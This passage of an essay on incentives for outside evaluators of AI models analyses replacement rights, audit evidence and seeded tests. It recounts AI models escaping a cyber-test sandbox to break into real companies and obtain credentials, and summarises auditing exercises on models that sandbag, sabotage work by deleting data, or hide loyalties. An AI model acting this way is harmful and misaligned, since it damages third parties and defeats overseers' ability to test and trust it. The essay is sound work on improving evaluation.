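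If an evaluator could save $200,000 a year by cutting corners, the threat of replacement would deter it only if its yearly profit were at least about $360,000 when half of its misses became known, or about $1.5 million when a tenth did. The table extends the example and shows how confident customers could be that the evaluator is careful after five years without a known miss, if they initially thought it equally likely to be careful or careless.

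| Share of misses that surface | f | q | Smallest v/c that makes care pay | Chance that the evaluator is careful after five clean years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.1 | 70% |
| Half | 0.025 | 0.10 | 1.8 | 60% |
| A tenth | 0.005 | 0.02 | 7.7 | 52% |
| A hundredth | 0.0005 | 0.002 | 74 | 50% |

Hazardous models may also appear less than once a year. If they appear once in five years on average and half of the misses surface, the required ratio is again 7.7. Delay matters less. If misses took three years longer to surface, the ratio would rise from 1.8 to about 2.7, because a later penalty counts for less.

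Paying evaluators more gives them more to lose if customers replace them, but also more to lose by upsetting a developer that can end their contract. Suppose that careful work adds to the yearly risk that the developer will drop the evaluator over unwelcome findings. When half of the misses surface, q − f is 0.075, so an added risk of 7.5 percentage points a year would cancel the threat from customers. Above that level, the evaluator would be more likely to keep its contract by being careless, however much the contract paid. When only a tenth of misses surface, an added risk of 1.5 percentage points would cancel the threat.

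Limiting the developer's power to dismiss an evaluator may therefore do more good than giving customers the same power. For example, the grid operator PJM needs a federal regulator's consent to end its market monitor's contract early.

The calculation is less convincing for an affiliate, because its profit belongs to the parent. If customers replaced the affiliate, its managers might return to jobs at the developer. An independent firm with several clients could lose all of them over one bad mistake, so it has more reason to be careful.

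The formula also ignores other reasons people do good work. Many evaluators presumably took the job because they worry about dangerous AI, and they may be careful whether or not customers threaten to replace them. The calculation is more useful for judging how much the right to replace evaluators would add to these motives. In these examples, the right adds little unless a large share of mistakes are discovered.

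### What customers learn from a clean record

It would take customers a long time to identify a careless evaluator from its record. In the example where half of the misses surface, a careful evaluator has an 88% chance of going five years without a known miss, and a careless one has a 59% chance. A customer who initially thought an evaluator equally likely to be careful or careless would therefore be only about 60% sure it was careful after five clean years. Reaching 90% would take about 27 clean years, and by then few customers would still be using the same evaluator or testing anything like the same models.

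A known miss is much more informative. It is four times as likely to come from a careless evaluator as from a careful one, so if the odds were even before the miss, there is now an 80% chance that the evaluator is careless. But in this example, customers who replaced an evaluator after every known miss would dismiss a careful one about a fifth of the time. With so few evaluators to choose from, they might also end up with a worse one.

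Seeded tests, in which somebody plants a known flaw in a model, could help customers learn faster by giving them more failures to examine. Without such tests, customers must wait for real failures, which the developer and the evaluator usually find out about first.

### The incidents at Irregular

A failure made public in the summer of 2026 shows how much can depend on the developer and evaluator. Irregular, an Israeli company, tested AI models' hacking abilities for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. The tests were supposed to run offline, but a configuration error left an internet connection open, and models from all four developers broke into real organisations' systems.

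Irregular's mistake was a failure of containment rather than passing a dangerous model as acceptable. But it was still a serious mistake by an evaluator, and enough became public to show how long it stayed hidden and what Irregular's clients did afterwards.

The tests asked a model to find information hidden in a made-up company's computers. In some cases the made-up company shared its name with a real one, and the model attacked the real one instead. In the most serious case at Anthropic, the model obtained passwords and other credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real organisation's data.

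The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents happened in April. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither company noticed the open connection until late July. OpenAI's disclosure of a separate incident, in which its models had broken into Hugging Face, prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

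The evidence had therefore been in the records for about three months, and Anthropic found it within two days once it had a reason to look. A record of a model connecting to a real company is clear evidence that containment failed. A missed hazard would probably take longer to find, because a test that the evaluator never thought to run leaves no record.

The public learned of the incidents at different times. Anthropic published its account on 30 July. OpenAI says Irregular told it on 29 July about an incident involving its models, and OpenAI disclosed this in early August. Meta also learned of its case from Irregular and confirmed it in August. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that Irregular declined on 7 August to say whether any other clients were affected.

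Google's Gemini model had also broken into three companies in May, and Irregular told Google at the end of July, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google made sure the three companies knew, but decided not to announce the incidents because the model had done no damage. The public learned of them only in September, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported them. Even if Google's customers had held a replacement right, they could not have used it over this failure for about four months, and Google knew about the failure for nearly two of those months.

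None of the four developers appears to have dropped Irregular. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both said in August that they were still working with the company. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google had worked with Irregular to change the testing process. In Globes' *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm*, Irregular's co-founder Omer Nevo said that the company had lost no clients and that its relationships with them had become stronger. He has an interest in saying so, but the developers' statements are consistent with his account.

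Investors do not seem to have been put off either. On 23 September, Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* reported on a funding round that was not yet final. Investors had valued the company at $450 million a year earlier.

The developers may have had good reasons to stay with Irregular. One error had caused all the incidents, and Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, says the company fixed it the same day. Anthropic accepted part of the blame, since it could have checked the connections or watched the tests as they ran. Nevo attributes the problem partly to instructions Anthropic gave its model, which Irregular could not see. A new contractor would have to learn the work from the beginning and might make a similar mistake.

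Even so, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the fix was good enough. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'* reports that Lahav blamed human error and time pressure at a London conference, and had disclosed few technical details by then. Time pressure would be a worrying cause because developers usually set the deadlines, and a replacement given the same deadlines would face the same pressure.

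The developers decided to keep Irregular, and the organisations whose systems the models had broken into had no say in who ran the tests. A committee of business users and insurers might have been less forgiving, but it would have had the same trouble finding another evaluator.

This affects the earlier calculation, which assumed that customers replace an evaluator after every known miss. If half of the misses surface but customers act on only one in five of those, the required ratio rises from 1.8 to 7.7, the same as when only a tenth surface and customers act on all of them. Customers could make the threat more credible by agreeing in advance which failures would lead to replacement and by having a substitute ready.

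## Do customers who can switch choose stricter evaluators or more lenient ones?

Customers who want a pass tend to choose lenient evaluators when they can switch. Studies of car inspections and company audits both find this, and a trial in India found that auditors became much more honest when the factories they audited could no longer choose them. Customers who lose money when a pass turns out to be wrong have good reason to prefer a strict evaluator, but they seldom get to choose, so there is much less evidence about what they do. Most of the customers who might hold rights over an AI evaluator both want a pass and would lose money if it were wrong.

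Whether customers choose stricter or more lenient evaluators affects what a replacement right would achieve. The calculation in the previous section assumed that customers dismiss an evaluator when they learn that it missed a hazard. But a customer who mainly wants a passing result might dismiss an evaluator for finding a hazard.

### Shopping for a pass

The most detailed evidence comes from vehicle emissions tests in New York State, where licensed private garages, dealers and petrol stations test the cars. The car's owner chooses the facility and wants the car to pass, because the owner pays for repairs if it fails. If a dirty car passes, other people breathe most of the pollution.

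Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. They counted each facility's rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, and compared pass rates after adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so roughly one in a hundred cars that would have failed passed instead. The first rival had about three times this effect. They estimate that competition led to at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years.

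Strict facilities lost business. Drivers whose car had failed were 11% less likely to return to the same facility the following year. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, but a loyal customer could spend thousands of dollars a year on repairs and servicing. An AI evaluator that also sells consulting or software to a developer would have a similar reason to please that developer.

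Busy areas might have higher pass rates for some other reason, so the study also looked at garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those run by police departments. These garages do not compete for customers, and they did not become more lenient when they had rivals nearby. With no rivals nearby, their pass rate was about four percentage points lower than that of similar garages open to the public.

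This mildly supports using an AI developer's affiliate as an evaluator, because it suggests that an in-house tester can be stricter than an outside one competing for work. But fleet vehicles may have been used more heavily than their age and mileage suggest. A police department also loses very little when one car needs a repair, whereas a developer could lose a lot by delaying a major release.

Competition raised pass rates most where cheating was easy. Mechanics could clear a car's stored fault codes just before a test, which also reset the computer's self-checks. The rules let cars from 1996 to 2000 take the test with two of these checks unfinished, but allowed newer cars only one. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on that of the newer ones. AI evaluators have far more discretion than these mechanics. METR's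 results for one OpenAI model, for instance, depended heavily on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

New facilities responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established facilities did. They needed customers quickly, since 40% of them closed within a year. But they started out stricter, and on these estimates they became more lenient than established facilities only when they had about five rivals nearby. Customers would need new AI evaluators to credibly threaten to replace their current one, and those new firms might be the most tempted to win clients by being lenient.

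The study cannot prove that competition caused the leniency, because owners choose where to open a garage. Fixed prices may have made the leniency worse, since a garage could not attract customers with a discount. Enforcement did not eliminate the leniency, although New York's motor vehicle department carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks in 2010 and then revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

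### When the factory cannot choose its auditor

If evaluators are lenient because the customers who choose them want to pass, they should be stricter when customers can't choose them. Researchers tested this in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where highly polluting factories must have a yearly environmental audit. The factory normally hires and pays the auditor, who measures its emissions and reports them to the state regulator.

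Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with the regulator, covering 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half continued as before. For the others, chosen at random, the trial made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900). Factories in the other group paid 24,000 on average.
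- Engineering colleges measured a random fifth of the auditors' readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on how well their readings matched these checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges' measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

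False reports of compliance were about 80% less common under the new rules. Some auditing firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more pollution at the factories where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

The factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of this reduction came from the dirtiest ones, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

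Gujarat's existing rules for auditors looked strict. A firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could remove its certificate for false reports. But the factory also chose the next auditor, so each firm still had a reason to build a reputation for leniency. Factories often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that some auditors never took them. Requiring AI developers to change evaluators every few years would have the same weakness if the developers chose the replacements.

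The trial introduced its changes together, so its results don't isolate the effect of random assignment. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. Some auditors still misreported. In the reformed group, 39% of auditors' readings for smoke particles were just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

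A second team can measure emissions from the same chimney a few days later and compare the result with a legal limit. AI evaluators rarely have such a clear standard, so a similar reform might do less to improve their judgement.

### Is every switch a search for leniency?

A company may change auditors to get a more lenient one, or just a cheaper or better one. Earlier American studies compared the old auditor's last opinion with the new auditor's first. They found that the new opinions were not generally more favorable to the company, and concluded that searching for a lenient auditor, which accountants call "opinion shopping", did not work.

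That comparison leaves out the opinion the old auditor would have given if the company had stayed. A struggling company might have an 80% chance of a bad opinion from its current auditor and a 50% chance from a new one. If it switches and still receives a bad opinion, it seems from the comparison to have gained nothing, even though switching reduced its risk.

Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, dealt with this by also using data on companies that kept their auditors. He estimated the opinion each company would probably have received if it had made the opposite choice, and found that British companies tended to make the choice more likely to bring a favourable opinion. In *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (2002), he found a similar result for American companies from 1996 to 1998 using the same method, but estimated that opinion shopping motivated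 only 17% of auditor dismissals.

Later studies mostly support him. Compliance Week's *SOX did not end audit opinion shopping, study says* describes research on more than 11,000 distressed companies from 2004 to 2012, after the United States had tightened its rules on auditors. The research found that companies could still switch to a firm less likely to raise concerns, and that switching this way was associated with a greater risk of audit failures. *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* found that companies also succeeded in shopping for clean opinions on the checks they use to keep their accounts accurate. This happened mainly where auditors faced a lot of competition, which fits the evidence from New York's garages.

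In Spain, companies could get a more favourable audit opinion by changing audit firms but not by changing the partner in charge within the same firm, according to Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*. One possible reason is that a firm's internal standards limit how lenient any one partner can be. If the same were true of AI evaluators, a developer would gain less from requesting different staff from the same evaluator than from hiring a different organisation.

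But some companies may switch in search of accuracy. *Same-Firm Audit Office Switches, Opinion Shopping and Earnings Quality* studied American companies that moved to another office of the same audit firm between 2000 and 2015. These moves reduced their chance of a "going concern" warning, an auditor's statement of doubt that a company can stay in business. The successful switchers tended to choose offices that gave few false warnings, and their accounts were of higher quality than other companies' accounts. They may have been healthy companies trying to avoid false warnings.

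An AI developer could have the same excuse. An evaluator that repeatedly objects to harmless models is doing poor work, and replacing it would be reasonable. Outsiders would struggle to tell this apart from shopping for a more lenient evaluator.

### Does competition itself lower standards?

Companies that issue bonds pay agencies to rate their risk of default. Investors use the ratings without paying. Issuers want high ratings because they lower the cost of borrowing, whereas investors want accurate ones. For a long time Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the business, and many policymakers thought more competition would improve the ratings.

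A third agency, Fitch, then grew quickly. Its share of ratings in the typical industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses these differences to examine how Fitch's growth affected its rivals' ratings.

Where Fitch had a larger share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings were less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one calculation, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated as safe, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

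One explanation is that issuers could threaten to take their business to Fitch. But Moody's and S&P also rated practically every corporate bond that Fitch rated, so issuers rarely dropped either agency entirely. Becker and Milbourn also suggest that competition reduced the future profits that Moody's and S&P could expect from a good reputation. If so, adding more AI evaluators would make them easier to replace but could also make each one less afraid of being replaced, since Klein and Leffler's argument depends on evaluators fearing the loss of those profits.

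In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute this result. After allowing for hidden differences between industries, they found no evidence that Fitch's growth had inflated ratings. Becker and Milbourn had tried to rule out such differences, for instance by checking that Fitch had not grown faster in industries where borrowing was booming. Because two careful studies disagree, credit ratings provide much weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial that an evaluator's incentives change its findings.

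### When the people who bear the loss can choose

A company's audit committee may come closest to giving the people who bear the loss a choice. Its members are directors who oversee the auditor on behalf of shareholders, who can lose money if the accounts are misleading. Lennox found that these committees were less likely to approve an auditor's dismissal when opinion shopping seemed to be the reason. He inferred this from companies' reports to the SEC and allowed for committees that took no part in the decision.

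So the committees could apparently recognise shopping at least some of the time, but the companies dismissed the auditors anyway. Independent members were also more likely to leave committees that had disapproved. Managers may have pushed them out, or they may have resigned to protect their reputations. A committee of AI customers could also be overruled and lose members if it had only a right to be consulted, and its members would need protection from the developer.

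Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared a credit-rating agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. This suggests that the source of payment influenced the ratings, but it does not show which agency predicted defaults better.

Another study they cite, by Griffin and Tang, compared two teams inside one rating agency. The team that monitored existing ratings of complex debt was more accurate than the more commercially minded team that issued them, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. An affiliate that reviewed a model after its release might similarly notice problems the original evaluators had a reason to overlook.

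People who would bear a loss do not always want a strict evaluator. Some pension funds can buy only bonds with a high enough rating, and insurers have to hold more capital against low-rated bonds. A fund manager who wants a risky, high-yielding bond might welcome a generous rating because it would let her buy the bond without breaking the rules. AI customers could also prefer lenient evaluators if their regulators or insurers allowed them to use only models that had passed an evaluation.

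Nor does a choice of sellers guarantee good service. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, whose work on credence goods the previous section mentioned, ran a laboratory experiment with Matthias Sutter, published in 2011. The 936 participants traded a service in which only the seller knew whether the buyer needed the cheap version or the expensive one. The researchers varied four conditions:

- Liability: the seller had to provide a service good enough to solve the buyer's problem.
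- Verifiability: the seller could not charge for a service it had not provided.
- Reputation: buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before.
- Competition: buyers could choose between sellers.

Liability made the market work much better, while verifiability and reputation had little effect. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but it did not make the market more efficient without liability. Being able to switch sellers did not solve the buyers' problem, even though they themselves bore the losses from bad service. The experiment had no outsiders who could be harmed, and its stakes were far smaller than an AI developer's. Still, it suggests that AI customers might gain more from making an evaluator pay for its mistakes than from being able to replace it.

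Insurers would be the most useful group to study because they can choose inspectors and must pay for some of the inspectors' mistakes. No comparable study appears to have measured whether inspectors chosen by insurers are stricter than inspectors chosen by the people being inspected.

### Where AI's customers stand

A business that builds on an AI model wants it early, before competitors have something better, but it also wants protection from failures, such as wrong advice to its customers. Which matters more depends on the business. A hospital might wait two months for a more thorough evaluation, while a company that uses the model to write advertisements probably would not.

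A rough calculation shows why even sensible business users might choose too lenient an evaluator. Suppose that a stricter one would delay a release at a total cost of D to the users. It would also reduce the chance of a serious failure by r. The failure would cause total harm of L, and the users would bear a share s of that harm. The stricter evaluator is in the users' interest only if:

**s × r × L > D**

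If everyone's losses counted, the condition would be r × L > D, leaving aside the developer's own costs.

Suppose the delay would cost 100 business users $200,000 each, making D $20 million. The stricter evaluator reduces the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one percentage point, which is worth $100 million on average, or five times what the delay costs the users. But if the users would bear only 5% of the harm, they would save $5 million on average and would do better with the lenient evaluator. They would prefer the stricter one only if they bore more than a fifth of the harm.

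These numbers are invented, but they show that customers' choice of evaluator depends heavily on who pays for a failure. Business customers would have less reason to want a strict evaluator if the developer promised to cover their losses, and more reason if the law made them pay for more of the harm to other people.

The table shows roughly where different groups stand.

| | Gain from an easy pass | Loss if the pass is wrong | Likely preference |
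|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Earlier sales | Lawsuits, lost trust, perhaps withdrawing the model | Lenient, unless it expects to pay for failures |
| Business user | Earlier access | Failures in its own products, but little of the wider harm | Depends on the product |
| Cloud provider | More use of its computers | Some damage to its reputation | Mostly lenient |
| Insurer | More business to insure | Claims, up to the policy limit | Strict about the hazards it covers |
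| Public buyer | Cheaper or better services | Harm to the public, and political blame | Mixed |
| People harmed who never bought the model | Little or nothing | Injury or financial loss, often without compensation | Strict, but they have no say |

A customer can also be strict about one hazard and careless about another. Business users see unreliable answers every day and would probably notice if an evaluator ignored them. They would have much less reason to check its work on biological weapons, since most of the victims of an attack would be other people. An evaluator that depended on these users could therefore test reliability very well and neglect the worst dangers.

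Separating the right to dismiss an evaluator from the right to choose the next one could limit shopping for lenient evaluators. Customers could vote to remove an evaluator for missed hazards or skipped tests, and an outside body could then pick its successor at random from a list of qualified organisations. Customers who wanted an easier pass would gain little from a dismissal, because the successor might be stricter. However, with so few evaluators in each subject, the list might have only one or two names.

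### The evidence from AI

No study has measured whether AI developers or their customers choose lenient evaluators. Customers other than developers have not had a chance to show their preferences, because none of them appears to have the right to replace an evaluator.

The developers' choices support both answers. Anthropic chose Accenture, a business partner it pays, as one would expect from a company looking for a friendly evaluator. But it also gave METR employee-like access and had no veto over METR's findings. OpenAI chose several respected groups but limited what they could see, so it may have had less need for a lenient evaluator. The developers that kept Irregular may have been satisfied with its repairs, or they may have had nobody else to hire.

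A developer that believes its model is safe can also have a selfish reason to choose a strict evaluator, because a pass from one will impress customers and regulators more than a pass from an evaluator that approves everything. This might explain why Anthropic chose METR, but so might the public pressure that followed the Hugging Face attack.

Lennox's method would be hard to apply to AI evaluation because it requires data on many companies, some that changed auditors and some that did not, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. AI evaluators also often publish measurements without passing or failing the model, so it is not always clear which result counts as lenient.

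Better records of evaluator changes would help. Lennox describes how listed companies in the United States must promptly disclose a change of auditor and any disagreements with the outgoing auditor over the previous two years. At the time of his study, many outgoing auditors also had to notify the SEC themselves, which made it harder for a company to hide the change. AI developers do not appear to have a similar duty, so a developer could quietly stop inviting an evaluator after a critical report, and outsiders might never learn that the decision was connected to the report.

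## How could an evaluator's failures be made visible enough to act on?

Giving an evaluator models with known flaws and counting how many it misses would be the quickest way to find out how careful it is. This works only if the evaluator cannot tell which models are tests and the flaws are about as hard to find as real ones. In exercises published in 2025 and 2026, capable auditors missed many planted flaws, so a fair test would also need a pass mark based on what good evaluators can achieve. Other checks, such as repeating some evaluations, can reveal mistakes that planted flaws would not. It also matters who assigns and pays the evaluator, and whether it loses money when it is wrong.

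### Seeded tests

If an evaluator passes a seeded model, one with a planted flaw, the tester knows immediately that the evaluator made a mistake, and nobody has been harmed.

US government investigators have tested other kinds of reviewer this way. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes a test of Energy Star, the federal label for energy-efficient products. Investigators set up four fake companies and submitted 20 invented products, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. Energy Star certified 15 of them, rejected two and had not answered on the other three when the investigation ended. It required independent checks for only four products, and the checks worked for two of them, where Energy Star itself had chosen the firm. According to Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement*, Energy Star then began to revamp its standards and certification process.

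Another test targeted the boards that must approve trials of experimental drugs and devices on people. Kutz (2009) told Congress in *Human Subjects Research* that investigators had invented a risky surgical device and sent a plan for testing it on women to three independent boards. One board approved the plan after minor edits, and its members thought it "probably very safe". A member of another called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The investigators had picked boards with light initial paperwork, so boards in general may do better.

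Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* reports that Coast IRB, the board that approved the plan, soon announced it would close. Irregular, by contrast, seems to have kept all its clients after its tests let AI models break into real companies. Failure on a seeded test is harder to explain away because the reviewer had everything it needed to give the right answer.

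Fake paperwork is easy to produce, but testing an AI evaluator requires a real model. Someone has to plant a flaw in it, confirm that the flaw works and make sure nobody releases the model by accident. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that accredited outside organisations test evaluators' skill, as they do for forensic laboratories, and hide some of the tests in routine work where possible. Nobody has yet set up such an organisation for AI evaluators.

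### Twenty tests a year

Suppose that an evaluator faces 20 seeded tests a year and customers replace it if it misses three or more. If it is careful and misses 5% of planted flaws, they will dismiss it in about 7.5% of years. If it is careless and misses 20%, they will dismiss it in about 79%. With a discount factor of 0.9, the earlier condition for when care pays becomes:

**v/c ≥ (1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.075) / (0.9 × (0.79 − 0.075)) ≈ 0.26**

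The yearly profit from the contract therefore needs to be only about a quarter of what the evaluator could save each year by being careless. If carelessness saved $200,000 a year, a profit of about $52,000 would be enough. Without seeded tests, the profit would need to be about $360,000 if half of the misses surfaced.

Customers would also learn much faster whether the evaluator was careful. If they initially thought it equally likely to be careful or careless, they would be 82% sure it was careful after one year with fewer than three misses, and 95% sure after two such years. In the earlier example, they were only 60% sure after five years without a known miss.

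Under this rule, a careful evaluator would still have about a one-in-three chance of dismissal over five years. Customers could instead retest an evaluator that failed, using a second set of 20 tests, and dismiss it only if it failed again. Each year, a careful evaluator would then have about a 0.6% chance of dismissal, and a careless one about 63%.

These results depend on the evaluator treating seeded models like any others. If it recognises them, it can test them carefully and cut corners on the rest. Audits of AI models have a similar problem. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) points out that regulatory audits are usually announced or easy to detect, so the audited companies can manipulate the results, sometimes without meaning to.

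If planted flaws are easier to find than real ones, a careless evaluator will catch most of them and score almost as well as a careful one. The table shows how this problem and the previous one weaken the threat.

| Seeded tests in a year | Chance of dismissal if careful | Chance of dismissal if careless | Smallest v/c that makes care pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tests, replaced after 3 misses | 7.5% | 79% | 0.26 |
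| The same, but the evaluator recognises half | 7.5% | 46% | 0.48 |
| The same, but it recognises nine in ten | 7.5% | 14% | 3.0 |
| The same, but it recognises them all | 7.5% | 7.5% | No profit is enough |
| 20 easy tests, with miss rates of 1% and 5% | 0.1% | 7.5% | 1.5 |
| 5 tests, replaced after 2 misses | 2.3% | 26% | 0.56 |

Testers do not need perfect secrecy, because an evaluator that recognised half of the seeded models would still have good reason to be careful. But 20 seeded models a year would be hard to hide. According to Kalkar and colleagues, leading developers release a model about every two months, so 20 fake releases would stand out among six real ones. Five would be easier to hide, and the table suggests they would still help considerably. Testers could also plant something smaller than a whole model, such as a false record in the documents for a real evaluation.

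Tests would be harder to keep secret from an evaluator that a developer owned. Testers would need the developer's help to plant a flaw in its newest model, and the developer would have a strong reason to want its own evaluator to pass. Only a few of the developer's staff should know about each test, and an outsider should control the timing.

### How many planted flaws do auditors find?

The example assumes that a careful evaluator would miss only one planted flaw in 20. Three published exercises suggest this is optimistic for hard-to-spot flaws.

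In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI tested whether auditors could detect "sandbagging", when a model hides how capable it is. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team had to work out which ones did.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Anthropic's own audit process on five models. Three had learned to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, but had not learned to hide the sabotage.

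Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent audited each model and had ten guesses at what was wrong with it.

| Exercise | Auditor | Access | Time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | A team of three or four | Could question the models and inspect their internal workings | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
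| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | The same team | Could also retrain the models | 80 person-hours | 2 of 5 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | One Anthropic researcher | Reports and transcripts from an automated auditing agent | 2 hours | 5 of 5 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, basic tools | An AI agent | Could chat with the model | A fixed amount of text for each attempt | 35.5% of attempts |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | An AI agent | Could also have another AI write varied prompts for the model | The same | 58% of attempts |

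In the first phase of the sandbagging exercise, the auditors missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly accused all three harmless ones. A real evaluator that did this would have delayed three safe releases and let a dangerous model through. Seeded tests should therefore include harmless models, or an evaluator could get a perfect score by objecting to everything. Others could copy the way Taylor and colleagues scored the auditors. To win, the team had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that each harmless one was, and to support its accusations with evidence a referee could follow.

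More access helped the team only slightly. Retraining on a single correct answer brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model, but it also improved some of the harmless ones, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at showing which models had done it. The AI agents did worse with tools for examining a model's internal workings than with the best tools that only sent it text.

Anthropic's auditor classified every model correctly in two hours, but he audits the company's real releases, and the three sabotaging models did not try to hide. The automated agent by itself clearly identified only one of the three. It had recorded damning behaviour by the other two, but lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of transcripts. An evaluator that relied on such summaries could have evidence of a hazard in its files and still pass the model.

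The success of Sheshadri and colleagues' agent depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. With one method, the best tool found more than 80% of the flaws. With another, it was only modestly or barely better than basic tools. The help auditors receive also matters. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), another such exercise, auditors received hints about the unwanted behaviour. Whoever designs a seeded test can therefore make it easy or nearly impossible, so neither the developer nor a rival evaluator should design it.

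These exercises are too small to show how often professional evaluators miss real hazards. Taylor and colleagues used one audit team and ten models, including five from a practice round, which they say is too few for statistical guarantees. But if good auditors miss about half of well-hidden flaws, the rule that dismisses an evaluator for three misses in 20 would dismiss nearly all good auditors.

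A fairer test would give several evaluators the same seeded models and base the pass mark on how the best of them do. Suppose careful evaluators miss 40% of hard flaws and careless ones miss 60%. Dismissing anyone who missed 11 or more of 20 would remove a careful evaluator in 13% of years and a careless one in 76%, so hard tests can still distinguish the two. Under this rule, the profit would need to be about 0.38 times the saving.

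Time may limit such a programme more than the statistics do. The auditors of the sandbagging models spent 240 person-hours on five models over the two phases. At that rate, one person would need about half a year to run 20 seeded tests, not counting the work of making the models.

### Repeating some of the real evaluations

Seeded tests can reveal only flaws that someone has thought to plant. To find others, a second team could repeat a random sample of real evaluations, as engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat. An outside body would pick the sample after the first evaluator had reported, so the evaluator could not save its best work for those cases. The second team should not see the first report until it finishes its own, and the developer would have to keep the exact version of the model and safeguards that the first evaluator tested.

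In the earlier example, the profit had to be 7.7 times the saving when only a tenth of missed hazards surfaced. If a second team repeats a fifth of the evaluations and finds 80% of the hazards that the first team missed, the required ratio falls to about 3.4. If the second team finds only 40%, because its methods and blind spots are similar to the first team's, the ratio is about 4.6. Choosing a second team with a different background would therefore help.

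Repeating a fifth of the work would cost roughly a fifth more, in a field that is already short of staff. Checking records is cheaper. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body inspect a mix of random evaluations, important ones and ones that drew credible complaints. If a conclusion lacked support, the evaluator would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense, and serious or repeated problems would stop it from getting new work. Such a review would find skipped tests and weak reasoning, but probably not a hazard that the tests missed.

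*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly calls for an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American companies.

Because evaluators might review each other's work, they could undermine these checks by going easy on each other. A second team can also be wrong, or get a different result by choosing another reasonable scoring rule. A disagreement should therefore prompt an investigation rather than automatically count as a miss.

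### Scoring predictions

An evaluator could also record predictions before a release, and someone else could score them later. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose two evaluators predict whether outsiders will break each of ten safeguards within 90 days, and outsiders break three. If the first gave each safeguard a 5% chance of breaking, its average score would be 0.27 (lower is better). If the second gave each a 30% chance, it would score 0.21. The first would have done worse than someone who said 50% every time and scored 0.25. Three months after the release, customers could see that the first evaluator had been too confident in the safeguards.

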